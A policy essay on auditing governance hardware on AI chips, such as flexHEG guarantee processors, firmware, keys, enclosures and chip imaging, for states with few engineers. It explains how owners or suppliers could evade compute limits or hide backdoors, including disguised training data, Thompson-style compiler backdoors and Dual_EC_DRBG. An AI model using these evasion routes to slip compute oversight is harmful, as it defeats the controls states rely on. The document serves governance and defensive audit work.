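# Auditing the governance hardware on AI chips when few states have the means

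## What governance hardware is and what an audit of it must show

Governance hardware means components on or beside an AI chip that verify, report or limit how people use the chip. AI chips, also called accelerators, are the processors that train and run large AI models. A leading developer needs many thousands of them, and a few companies make nearly all of them, so some proposals for governing AI start with chips rather than software, which anyone can copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report how much computation went into a training run, prove roughly where they are, show which other chips they connect to, or stop working without a current licence.

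An exporter or an ally may ask a state with no chip industry to buy chips with governance hardware, host them in a data centre on its soil, or join an agreement under which other countries' chips carry the hardware. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, makes the case for agreeing, since the right hardware could let exporters sell AI chips widely and still keep detailed guarantees about their use. Officials also hear that they need not take the hardware on trust, because its makers will publish the design and firmware for anyone to check. The value of that assurance is much less clear for a state with few chip engineers and no laboratory for taking chips apart.

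Governance hardware on AI chips is already a political issue. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest among US policymakers in checking where exported chips are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes a bill under negotiation in November as part of the annual US defence bill. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* connects the dispute in China over Nvidia's H20 chip with buyers' worries about embedded controls.

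### The flexHEG design

The fullest public design is the flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. David "davidad" Dalrymple originated the concept, and an August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, gave an early outline. ARIA, a British government research agency, then commissioned a three-part study. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), lays out the design.

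The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor placed next to an ordinary AI chip and its memory, where it can see the data and instructions travelling to and from the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the study, proposes a stricter version in which everything that enters or leaves the AI chip has to pass through the guarantee processor, so the AI chip can stay a black box. A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If its sensors detect someone breaking in, the device wipes its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign statements. Designers can also make the device permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses across it.

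The device signs each claim with a private key that never leaves it, so anyone who holds the matching public key can confirm which device signed the claim and that nobody has altered it since. Devices can also combine their claims, so a developer could prove that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact figure.

Petrie and Aarne work through that example. Each device starts with a new session number and a counter at zero. When it sends data to another device, it attaches a log listing every device whose work could have contributed to that data and how many operations each performed. The recipient merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure where a device appears in both. A single running total would count some operations twice. If device A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back,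 then A would add B's total to its own and report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. For a million devices the full log takes about 30 megabytes, which is negligible compared with normal traffic. The difficulty is that an owner could feed in the results of an earlier training run disguised as outside data. To prevent this, the device would have to require an auditor's account of incoming data, or hold the data back, possibly for months.

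The device described so far only reports, but its firmware can also enforce a ruleset, for instance by refusing to train models above a certain size unless they include particular safety features. The design deliberately leaves open who sets the ruleset, which could be anyone from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. To control who sets it, the guarantee processor holds a list of *n* approved parties and accepts new firmware only when at least *k* of them have signed it. An update can also change *k* or the list.

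Owners might ignore an update they dislike, so the device can require a new update or licence at intervals, say every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrives. In *flexHEG*, a talk setting out the original specification, Davidad wanted a much shorter interval, perhaps ten minutes, so that the system could respond to an emergency. A shorter interval also gives a state that hosts the chips less time to object before its data centre stops.

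Petrie and colleagues argue that a device built only for verification gives governments no power to coerce that they did not already have. That seems right for a device that only produces signed claims, but it no longer holds once a chip needs somebody else's licence to keep running. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state that makes its own chips could leave such an arrangement by going back to chips without governance hardware. A state with no chip industry can do this only if someone else will sell it those chips.

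### Firmware, the root of trust and hardware Trojans

Firmware is low-level code that runs on a hardware component and controls it. AI chips already contain a lot of it. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each of its graphics chips, and some of these make up a system processor with access to everything on the chip. In a flexHEG, the guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules, so anyone who can change the firmware can change the rules.

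Secure boot, the usual defence, checks the firmware's signature when the device powers up and runs the firmware only if an approved party has signed it. Rollback protection also checks the version number, so that an attacker cannot reinstall an old version with a known vulnerability. The component that performs these checks is called the root of trust. Nothing on the device checks this component, and every other security check on the device assumes that it works correctly. Bad design or a physical attack can make it fail. On a device without the right protections, an attacker who disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check can get the device to accept unapproved firmware.

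Attestation is a signed statement by a device about the firmware or workload it is running. A regulator could request one remotely to learn which version of the rules a chip is applying. But a device with a corrupt root of trust can sign a false statement, so regulators still need an audit to justify trusting the hardware.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys the available countermeasures and finds that no single one is sufficient. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) takes three examples of Trojans from that survey: tainted circuit blocks from outside suppliers, changes to the chemical doping of individual transistors, and one piece of silicon swapped for another during packaging. Firmware updates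 cannot repair any of these once the chip is in use.

### Two claims, two kinds of worry

An audit has to support two claims that people often treat as one. The *no-hidden-functions* claim is that the hardware does nothing secret against the state that uses it. The *no-evasion* claim is that no other party can evade the rules or falsify the reports.

Davidad's specification draws nearly the same line, using the standard vocabulary of information security. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read your data, integrity means that nobody can tamper with it, and availability means that nobody can erase it or stop you from computing. The owner must be able to trust a flexHEG on confidentiality and integrity, whatever firmware it later receives. The governing authority must be able to trust it on availability, meaning that the chip will not run a computation the policy forbids, even when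 the owner has covert help from a foreign government. The owner also gets one assurance about availability, that only openly disclosed policies can stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne keep the division in their design goals, listing backdoors for surveillance or control separately from deliberate flaws that let insiders escape the guarantees.

The importance of each claim depends on why the state is considering the hardware. A state that wants chips for its hospitals and tax office mostly needs to know that no foreign agency can read the data or switch the machines off. A weakness that let local engineers evade a training limit would trouble the exporter far more than the buyer. A state that has signed an agreement because it fears a neighbour's military AI is mainly interested in no-evasion, and the chips in question are in the neighbour's data centres. It therefore needs evidence about devices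 it may never touch, whereas the buyer of hospital chips can at least open a few of its own.

The amount of evidence an audit needs also varies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, sorts attacks by how many devices the attacker must compromise. Breaking a rule about the development of large models takes a great many, while breaking a rule about how people deploy or fine-tune a model can take a few, and smuggling a powerful model out of the controlled system may take one. An audit that can rule out mass tampering may therefore be enough for a limit on training but nearly useless for keeping a model contained. By contrast, a hidden function such as an off-switch has to be added only once to a shared design to reach every chip the state owns.

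Some flaws defeat both claims. Someone who stole enough update keys could push out firmware that spies on owners or firmware that exempts a friend from the rules. Still, a finding on one claim does not apply to the other, so a state that reads someone else's audit has to ask which claim the auditors examined.

### The links that must all hold

Either claim depends on several narrower ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the core requirement for hardware whose designer the other side distrusts. A verifier must check that the manufactured part matches the claimed design and that the design has no backdoor. For a flexHEG, including its firmware, keys and enclosure, there are eight of these narrower claims.

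| Link | What has to be true | What publication opens to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rules as written leave no loophole and grant no secret power | All of it |
| Logical design | The circuit description does what the specification requires and nothing else | All of the guarantee processor; probably not the AI chip |
| Firmware source | The code applies the rules and has no exploitable flaw | All of it |
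| Compiled firmware | The code on the device comes from the published source | Only with a way to match the two |
| Keys | Only the agreed parties can sign updates, and no copy of a device's own key exists elsewhere | Nothing beyond the procedure on paper |
| Manufactured chip | The silicon matches the logical design | Only a reference for comparison |
| Enclosure | It detects every practical way in, on each unit | The drawings, not the state of a given unit |
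| Later updates | Each new version passes the same checks before devices install it | Only if the source comes out in time |

The advertised "open design" covers the top of this table well, but reviewers can read a published design and still miss its weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie recall the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, both of them public documents.

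Openness helps less further down the stack, because signing keys have to stay secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a chip's designer usually has the authority to sign its firmware, so the parties need a way to be sure the designer does not abuse it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, calls whoever holds the licence-signing key the governing authority. On that view, reading all the source code would not tell a state who governs its chips.

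Enclosures are hard to audit because mathematical proof, which works reasonably well on code and logic, works poorly on physical barriers, and because makers of secure casings tend to keep their methods secret. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale in 2025 with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such hardware, and found little public information about how any of them resist tampering. They think a determined state could probably break the best enclosures now available, but they cannot say what it would cost per device.

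The table only hints at the gap left by the AI chip itself. Petrie and Aarne want a separate guarantee processor partly because it can be small and simple, and its maker can publish its design without revealing the trade secrets of the much larger AI chip beside it. Auditing only the guarantee processor may be enough for no-evasion, since it monitors everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. It is not quite enough for no-hidden-functions, because a timer hidden in the proprietary AI chip could shut that chip down on a chosen date, and even a perfect audit of the guarantee processor would not reveal it.

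Every link has to hold, so small doubts about each one add up. A state that was 95% sure of each of the eight links, and treated them as independent, would be only about 66% sure of the whole. The figure is illustrative, because the links are not independent (one corrupt factory could compromise several of them). Still, it suggests that more work on the source code, the easiest part to read, adds little assurance while the keys and the silicon remain unchecked.

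### How far the technology has come by late 2026

No complete flexHEG exists yet. Petrie and Aarne mention one early prototype, which takes fine-grained measurements of a chip's power use but falls far short of a guarantee processor that controls an AI chip from inside a sealed enclosure. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 governance mechanisms for readiness. It rated on-chip metering of computation, the category that includes flexHEGs, as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development and that wide deployment would take another 4 years. Counting from the end of 2026, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, whereas Petrie and Aarne had hoped for deployment at scale by 2027.

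FlexHEG projects have had little funding. Two philanthropic funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, gave them about $4 million in November 2024, and ARIA paid for the three-part study. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million, and that designing an open guarantee processor alone would take 10 to 40 person-years. By early 2026 there seemed to be no active flexHEG project. Even so, four of the eight proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) already include on-chip verification.

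Cankaya and colleagues have proposed a device that would avoid part of the problem. It would record a data centre's outside traffic and contain no processor that both sides must trust. It too is still a specification, but they expect a small team could demonstrate it in a few months.

Chips on the market already have some of the features that governance hardware needs. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) finds that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial makers don't design against physical attacks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that nobody can add location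 checks or licensing to many of the chips already in service, because they lack the necessary firmware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects older chips to run for years with limited guarantees or none.

A state that receives an offer in the next few years is therefore unlikely to get a finished flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues expect the first versions to combine existing commercial security features with a modified network card, and to rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical protection. They concede that such a system would not be entirely trustworthy, partly because no international body would have watched the chips being made. Much of it would also be proprietary, so an outside auditor could not check even the items in the upper rows of the table.

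## Auditing the published design and firmware

When a supplier publishes a flexHEG's specification, circuit description and firmware source, a state can start auditing before it has any chips. Its auditors read the specification, review the logical design and the source code, and test both. They then prove the most important properties mathematically, rebuild the firmware from source and compare the result with what the device runs. They have to repeat the whole process after every update.

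Nobody has timed this work on a complete flexHEG, so the estimates below are rough extrapolations for a small guarantee processor. They draw on Britain's centre for checking Huawei equipment, on earlier software proofs and on what chip makers spend on checking their own designs.

| Step | People it needs | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| Read the specification | Cryptographers, chip architects, a lawyer who knows the agreement | Weeks |
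| Review the logical design and firmware source | Chip designers, embedded-security engineers | 1 to 2 person-years |
| Test and fuzz | Verification engineers with simulation servers | 7 to 28 person-years from scratch, much less with the maker's own tests |
| Prove key properties | Specialists in formal verification | Up to 20 person-years by hand, perhaps months with AI |
| Rebuild the firmware and compare | Build engineers with access to devices | Days if the maker planned for it, years if not |
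| Repeat for each update | A standing team with all these skills | Continuous |

### Reading the specification

Auditors look for loopholes in what a specification requires and for things it should forbid but doesn't mention, which are harder to spot. CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, which came out of a 2013 workshop of American chip and software experts, notes that chip specifications can run to thousands of pages and generally don't say what the chip should not do. Chip makers therefore mostly check whether a chip does its job, and seldom whether it does anything else. The claim that a chip has no hidden functions depends on that second check, so auditors may have to write the missing requirements themselves. For example, they might require that nothing except an expired licence can switch off the AI chip.

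A specification can also contain a weakness that most readers will not recognise. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Devices make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The National Security Agency (NSA) helped to develop the method, and NIST, the US standards agency, published it in 2006 as one of four recommended generators.

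The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding one to another. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it replaces *s* with the x-coordinate of *sP*, then outputs the x-coordinate of *sQ* with 16 bits cut off. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *sP*, whose x-coordinate is the generator's next secret, so that person can predict every later output.

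Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom described this possibility in a 2005 patent application. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented the attack in a short talk at the Crypto conference, adding that they were not accusing NIST of planting anything. NIST left the generator in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator and dropped it from the standard in 2015. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another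 point. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knows *d*.

Publication helped outsiders describe the attack within about a year of NIST's standard, but NIST took six more years to act. A code review would have found nothing wrong, because even software that followed the standard perfectly had the weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that designers should have to justify every choice to an international review, which would make it harder to hide an ulterior motive. For a constant such as *Q*, the designers could show that they derived it by a public procedure that gave them no control over its value.

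### Reviewing and testing the design and source code

Engineers write a chip's logical design in a hardware description language, so reviewers can read it much as they read software. They determine, for example, which parts of the guarantee processor can change a stored limit on training, or whether a debugging port still works after the device leaves the factory. In the firmware, they focus on code that checks signatures and version numbers and code that handles data from outside.

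The auditors then run the logical design in simulation and the firmware on test boards. They also fuzz both, feeding them huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for failures. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) reports that checking a logical design often takes up to 70% of a chip project's resources. Checking would take 7 to 28 of the 10 to 40 person-years that Petrie and Aarne estimate for an open guarantee processor, if the 70% share applied there. An auditor can avoid much of this work by rerunning the maker's own tests, but those tests mostly cover problems the maker anticipated.

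Tests are also poor at finding sabotage. Suppose a hidden circuit shuts the chip down when it receives one particular 64-bit number. At a billion tests a second, trying every number would take about 585 years. A reviewer who reads the design has a better chance of spotting the circuit, unless the saboteur has spread it over several innocent-looking modules.

Publishing code does not mean anyone competent has read it. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) records 5,087 flaws that the company's Claude models had found in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. Anyone could have read that code for years. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that one model had rated high or critical in severity, and Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real. Even after disclosure, Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws.

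A flexHEG's designers could start from an existing open root of trust, and Aarne and Petrie name two candidates. OpenTitan is a complete design for a security chip. Google launched the project in 2019, and the British non-profit lowRISC runs it. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a smaller block that sits inside a data-centre processor or AI chip.

Outsiders have partly reviewed both designs. In 2022 Pascal Nasahl of Graz University of Technology, working with engineers from Google and lowRISC, analysed how parts of OpenTitan respond when an attacker causes faults. They found serious weaknesses in an unprotected encryption block and contributed fixes. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) cites another security verification of OpenTitan, by Ryan Kastner and colleagues. The security firm NCC Group assessed an early version of Caliptra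 for Microsoft in August and September 2023. Nasahl's co-authors and NCC Group's client had a stake in the designs under review. A suspicious state would want reviewers without such ties, though the ties don't make the findings wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists highly vetted open designs for secure boot as an unmet research need.

AI can now do part of the reviewing. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents examine the module of Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator design where configuration commands enter. The agents identified what needed protecting, proposed an attack and wrote the tests. In simulation, 30 of 31 commands reached the chip's internal units without any check on the sender's privileges, and the other went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues note that another part of a finished chip might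 block such commands, so the whole chip may not be vulnerable. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) uses language models to compare hardware with its specification and catch bugs that standard test set-ups miss.

### Proving key properties and choosing what to prove

A formal proof can cover every case, whereas tests cover only a sample. The auditors describe the code in precise mathematical terms, state a property such as "no unsigned firmware ever runs", and prove that it always holds. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. A state with few specialists can run the checker on a proof from a party it distrusts, which takes far less skill than finding the proof.

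Finding proofs used to be very slow. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof work on seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system), at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The kernel itself has only about 8,700 lines of code, according to Tolmach and Klaus's *The proof is in the spec* (2026).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how quickly formal verification has scaled up. In October, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. To do this, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements and proved them. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that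 fuzzing had missed. The code was compiled for RISC-V, the processor family that OpenTitan and Caliptra use.

The new work proves somewhat less than the comparison with seL4 suggests. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires. According to *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026), the proofs for the 123 libraries show that programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of the computer. Firmware could meet that standard while silently ignoring a limit on training.

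Other projects come closer to what a guarantee processor needs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, on RISC-V. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents moved a verified compiler to a different proof system in six weeks, although its original developers had already worked out how to prove it correct. Cost may also become less of a barrier to verifying hardware. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) notes that industrial proof tools for chips are expensive and have restrictive licences, and presents an AI pipeline that uses only free tools.

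Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification firm Runtime Verification, argue that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. A proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its definitions, not that the definitions describe the real code or that the conclusion is the one people wanted proved.

In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of a widely used database program, and it essentially returned a textbook model of the underlying method. The model passed every check but had little to do with the program itself. In the same benchmark, formal models written by leading AIs scored nearly 100% on syntax but only around 46% on agreement with the code. In another study, researchers gave an AI the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The AI wrote a formal version in which *x* had to be a whole number. No whole number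 satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the premise was impossible and the false claim became provable.

Proving that governance hardware follows its specification does not show that the specification is secure. Even if auditors proved that a flexHEG's counters add up operations correctly, an owner could still evade the limit by disguising earlier results as outside data. Similarly, a correct proof that a device faithfully implements the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG would do harm, because it would reassure people about a generator they should not use.

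A proof can also fail to cover the machine that runs the code. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes verified firmware for small controllers, but the interpreter that runs it has not yet been verified. Proofs about software normally assume that the processor follows its instructions, so they don't cover attacks that disturb the supply voltage. Keles (2026) remarks in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified", so a state that hears the phrase should ask for the exact theorem and the assumptions behind it. The xv6 project used a good method for reducing how much auditors must read. Its source tree has about 1.6 million lines for the proof system, and the team used a tool to find the definitions that the meaning of the main theorems depends on. Auditors need to study those definitions closely and can leave most of the rest to the proof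 checker.

### Rebuilding the firmware and Thompson's compiler

Devices run binary code, which a compiler produces from the source. To check that the supplier's binary came from the published source, the auditors compile that source themselves and compare the two binaries. They should match bit for bit, except for the supplier's signature, which the auditors cannot reproduce.

The binary an auditor compiles from the published source often doesn't match the supplier's, for innocent reasons. Compilers can write the date or a folder name into the output, and a different compiler version may arrange the same instructions differently. Unless the supplier has removed these sources of variation, an auditor can't easily tell a harmless difference from a malicious one. A *reproducible build* gives everyone the same binary from the same source and tools. Suppliers need to plan for reproducible builds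 early, because adding them to a large product later can take years.

Reproducible builds still depend on the compiler. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described altering a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source could have seen this, so he made a second alteration that inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After compiling that version once, he could delete both from the source. Anyone who later rebuilt the compiler from the clean source had to use the existing binary, which inserted the backdoor again. If every auditor used that compiler, all their builds would match and all would contain the backdoor.

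In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed a countermeasure to compiler backdoors. Auditors compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the final binary is identical to the suspect one, the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source, unless the second compiler has a matching backdoor. Auditors can also prove properties of the binary itself, as Anthropic and Theorem did. The proof then doesn't rely on the compiler being free of bugs, which is also the reason *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives for working on binaries.

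Thompson's problem also arises in attestation, this time inside the device. The signed statement contains a short fingerprint of the firmware, which the chip's permanent boot code calculates. An auditor who has rebuilt the firmware can compare this fingerprint with the expected one, but corrupt boot code could report the expected fingerprint no matter what firmware it had loaded. Further queries to the device won't help, because the same code controls the responses.

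Auditors therefore need another way to see what the device runs, such as reading its memory directly. The secure enclosure makes this difficult because it reacts to an inspector as it would to any intruder. Auditors would have to read the memory before the factory seals the enclosure, or sacrifice some finished devices. Even then, they would have to physically inspect the chip to confirm the boot code, which is part of the silicon.

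### What Britain learned from Huawei's code

The best-documented state audit of a foreign supplier's code took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre opened in 2010, under an agreement between the British government and the Chinese company, to examine Huawei equipment in British telephone networks. A 2019 note by the law firm Skadden called that year's report on the centre the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any government up to then.

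The centre belonged to a Huawei subsidiary and worked within an annual budget that it agreed with Huawei, so the supplier was in effect paying for its own audit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the work programme and arranged security clearances at the level intelligence officers need, which typically took six months. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

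According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year, despite the pandemic. That is about 1.3 person-years per report, including management. Huawei supplied source code and equipment, but was late in meeting six of the nine hardware requests. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of which products the centre examined.

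The centre struggled for years to show that the code it read was the code in use. In its 2018 report, quoted by Commsrisk, the board said every product should have repeatable builds so that the centre could match installed binaries to source. The board also found, according to Capacity Media, that Huawei had poor control over security-critical software from outside suppliers. By the end of 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei had provided source that met the NCSC's matching standard for eight product builds. It had promised the same for all new official releases of its network products in Britain.

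The board's confidence fell as the centre learned more. In its 2016 report the board advised that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security. In its 2018 report it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks would stay sufficiently mitigated in the long term. Li and Soo reported the same verdict in 2019, and the board's view that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects. In 2020, as Converge Digest recounts, the board described a flaw of "national significance" and had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's plan to improve. In its 2021 report the board found no overall improvement in Huawei's software engineering and security, although Huawei had fixed all the individual vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020.

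The centre's analysts, whom the board called world-class, found plenty of ordinary bugs, but Huawei's code was too disorderly for anyone to promise that no serious ones remained. In code like that, a deliberate backdoor can look the same as a careless mistake. A guarantee processor should be far easier to audit than a range of telephone equipment, provided its designers keep it small and make its builds reproducible from the start. The British experience also suggests that, before an audit begins, a state should settle who chooses the products, how quickly the supplier must deliver hardware, and whether the supplier can cut the budget.

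Problems could also take years to fix after they were found. In 2018 the board and the network operators told Huawei that long-term reliance on an ageing operating system was unacceptable. At the start of 2021, a quarter of the affected circuit boards still needed attention.

### Auditing every update

An audit applies to one version of the firmware. If a new version came every three months and auditing it took as much work as an average Huawei report, about five people would have to work on it full time. Auditors can save effort by reading only the changes, but a small change may undermine code elsewhere that they have already approved. Proofs help because auditors can rerun the checker to see which proofs no longer hold.

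Security patches leave auditors less time, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw more easily. A state that waits for its auditors to check a patch leaves its chips exposed in the meantime, but installing the patch immediately means trusting code they have not read. AI could shorten the wait, though not equally for all states. CyberScoop reported in May 2026 that Anthropic planned to give US and allied governments its restricted bug-finding model before any wider release.

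A state could agree with the other parties on an emergency procedure before it accepts the hardware. Routine updates would wait until its auditors had rebuilt and reviewed them. An emergency patch would be installed immediately but would expire after perhaps 30 days unless the auditors approved it. The agreement would also have to specify what the device does if the patch expires, since going back to the old firmware would reopen the flaw and stopping the chip would penalize the state for its auditors' delay.

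## Checking that manufactured chips match the design

A factory could receive a flawless design and still make a slightly different chip, so auditors have to inspect the chips as well as the design files. The most thorough inspection destroys the chip, so they examine a random sample and infer what the rest are probably like.

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, since very few people have the equipment to find one. The study also noted that no formal process existed for ensuring that hardware is trustworthy throughout the supply chain.

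### The layout file

Auditors need more than the published circuit description to compare the chip with. Sisejkovic and colleagues explain that software first turns the description into a *netlist*, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then positions every gate and routes the wires to produce the *layout*, the geometric drawing the factory works from.

Auditors can't count on recreating the layout themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the design software may give a different result on each run, and that it can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once for a modern chip. The supplier therefore has to provide the layout, but may not be free to, because a layout reveals details of the factory's process. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from hardware. They conclude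 that researchers can legally publish images of a chip, together with the correct answers for the reconstruction, only when both the design and the factory's design kit are open. If a guarantee processor is described as open, a state should ask early whether that includes the layout.

Once the auditors have the layout, they check it against the logical design, which requires only computers, and check the chip against the layout, which requires a laboratory. If they have no layout they can trust, they must reconstruct the circuit from images of the chip and compare that with the logical design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this last task among its open research problems.

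### From a finished device to a circuit

The auditors must choose which chips to examine, since a dishonest supplier would hand over good ones. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, sketches one procedure. The maker registers every chip in a batch, and a public source of random numbers then shuffles the list. The organisers can also register some chips that they have altered, and keep a sealed record of which ones, to test whether the examiners notice. One problem the post raises is that an examiner might falsely report a Trojan after destroying the chip that could have disproved the report.

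Aarne and Petrie would have auditors fuzz each sampled device and then trigger its tamper response to confirm that it disables itself, before anyone opens the device and images the chip.

Technicians first remove the package to reach the circuit. Acid dissolves plastic, the most common packaging material, and a milling machine can cut away a metal lid that covers several chips. They often sacrifice one chip to make a cross-section, which shows the material and thickness of each layer. They then delayer the others, removing one layer at a time by polishing, chemical etching or ion bombardment. They have to keep the surface flat and stop before they damage the next layer.

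A scanning electron microscope photographs each layer as it appears and can show details a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. Each picture covers only a small area, so the microscope takes a grid of overlapping pictures. Software stitches these into one image per layer and lines the layers up. Image-recognition programs then pick out the wires, the transistors and the vertical connections between layers, and use them to rebuild the netlist.

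Each stage introduces errors. A speck of dust can hide part of the circuit, and uneven polishing can leave residue or wear a layer away. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several samples of the same chip and that some manual correction is unavoidable. They report that the preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars, which is one reason few states own it.

The same method can check the permanent boot code, which auditors cannot confirm by querying the device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking only the first stage of this code, so that the search covers a small area of memory. However, imaging cannot show whether the factory kept copies of the devices' private keys. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which deals with protected areas inside processors, treats the secrecy of keys during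 manufacture and the chip's match to its design as separate assumptions. Imaging can also miss some alterations to a chip.

### A trial on four generations of chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public test of chip imaging, which covered chips from four manufacturing generations. The industry names these generations in nanometres, and a smaller number means smaller features and a newer process.

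The researchers could not alter finished chips, so they altered the design files. A red team changed ten logic cells in each chip's file without telling the blue team which ones. To the blue team, who had the chip and the altered file, six cells on each chip looked as if they had been replaced with another type, and four looked as if they had been added where the design had only filler. Across all the chips, the blue team had to find 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

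Researchers milled and etched each chip from the back to expose the bottom layer, which holds the logic cells, and photographed it. Software then lined up the images with the design file and checked the cells one by one.

| Generation | Area | Microscope time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
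| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

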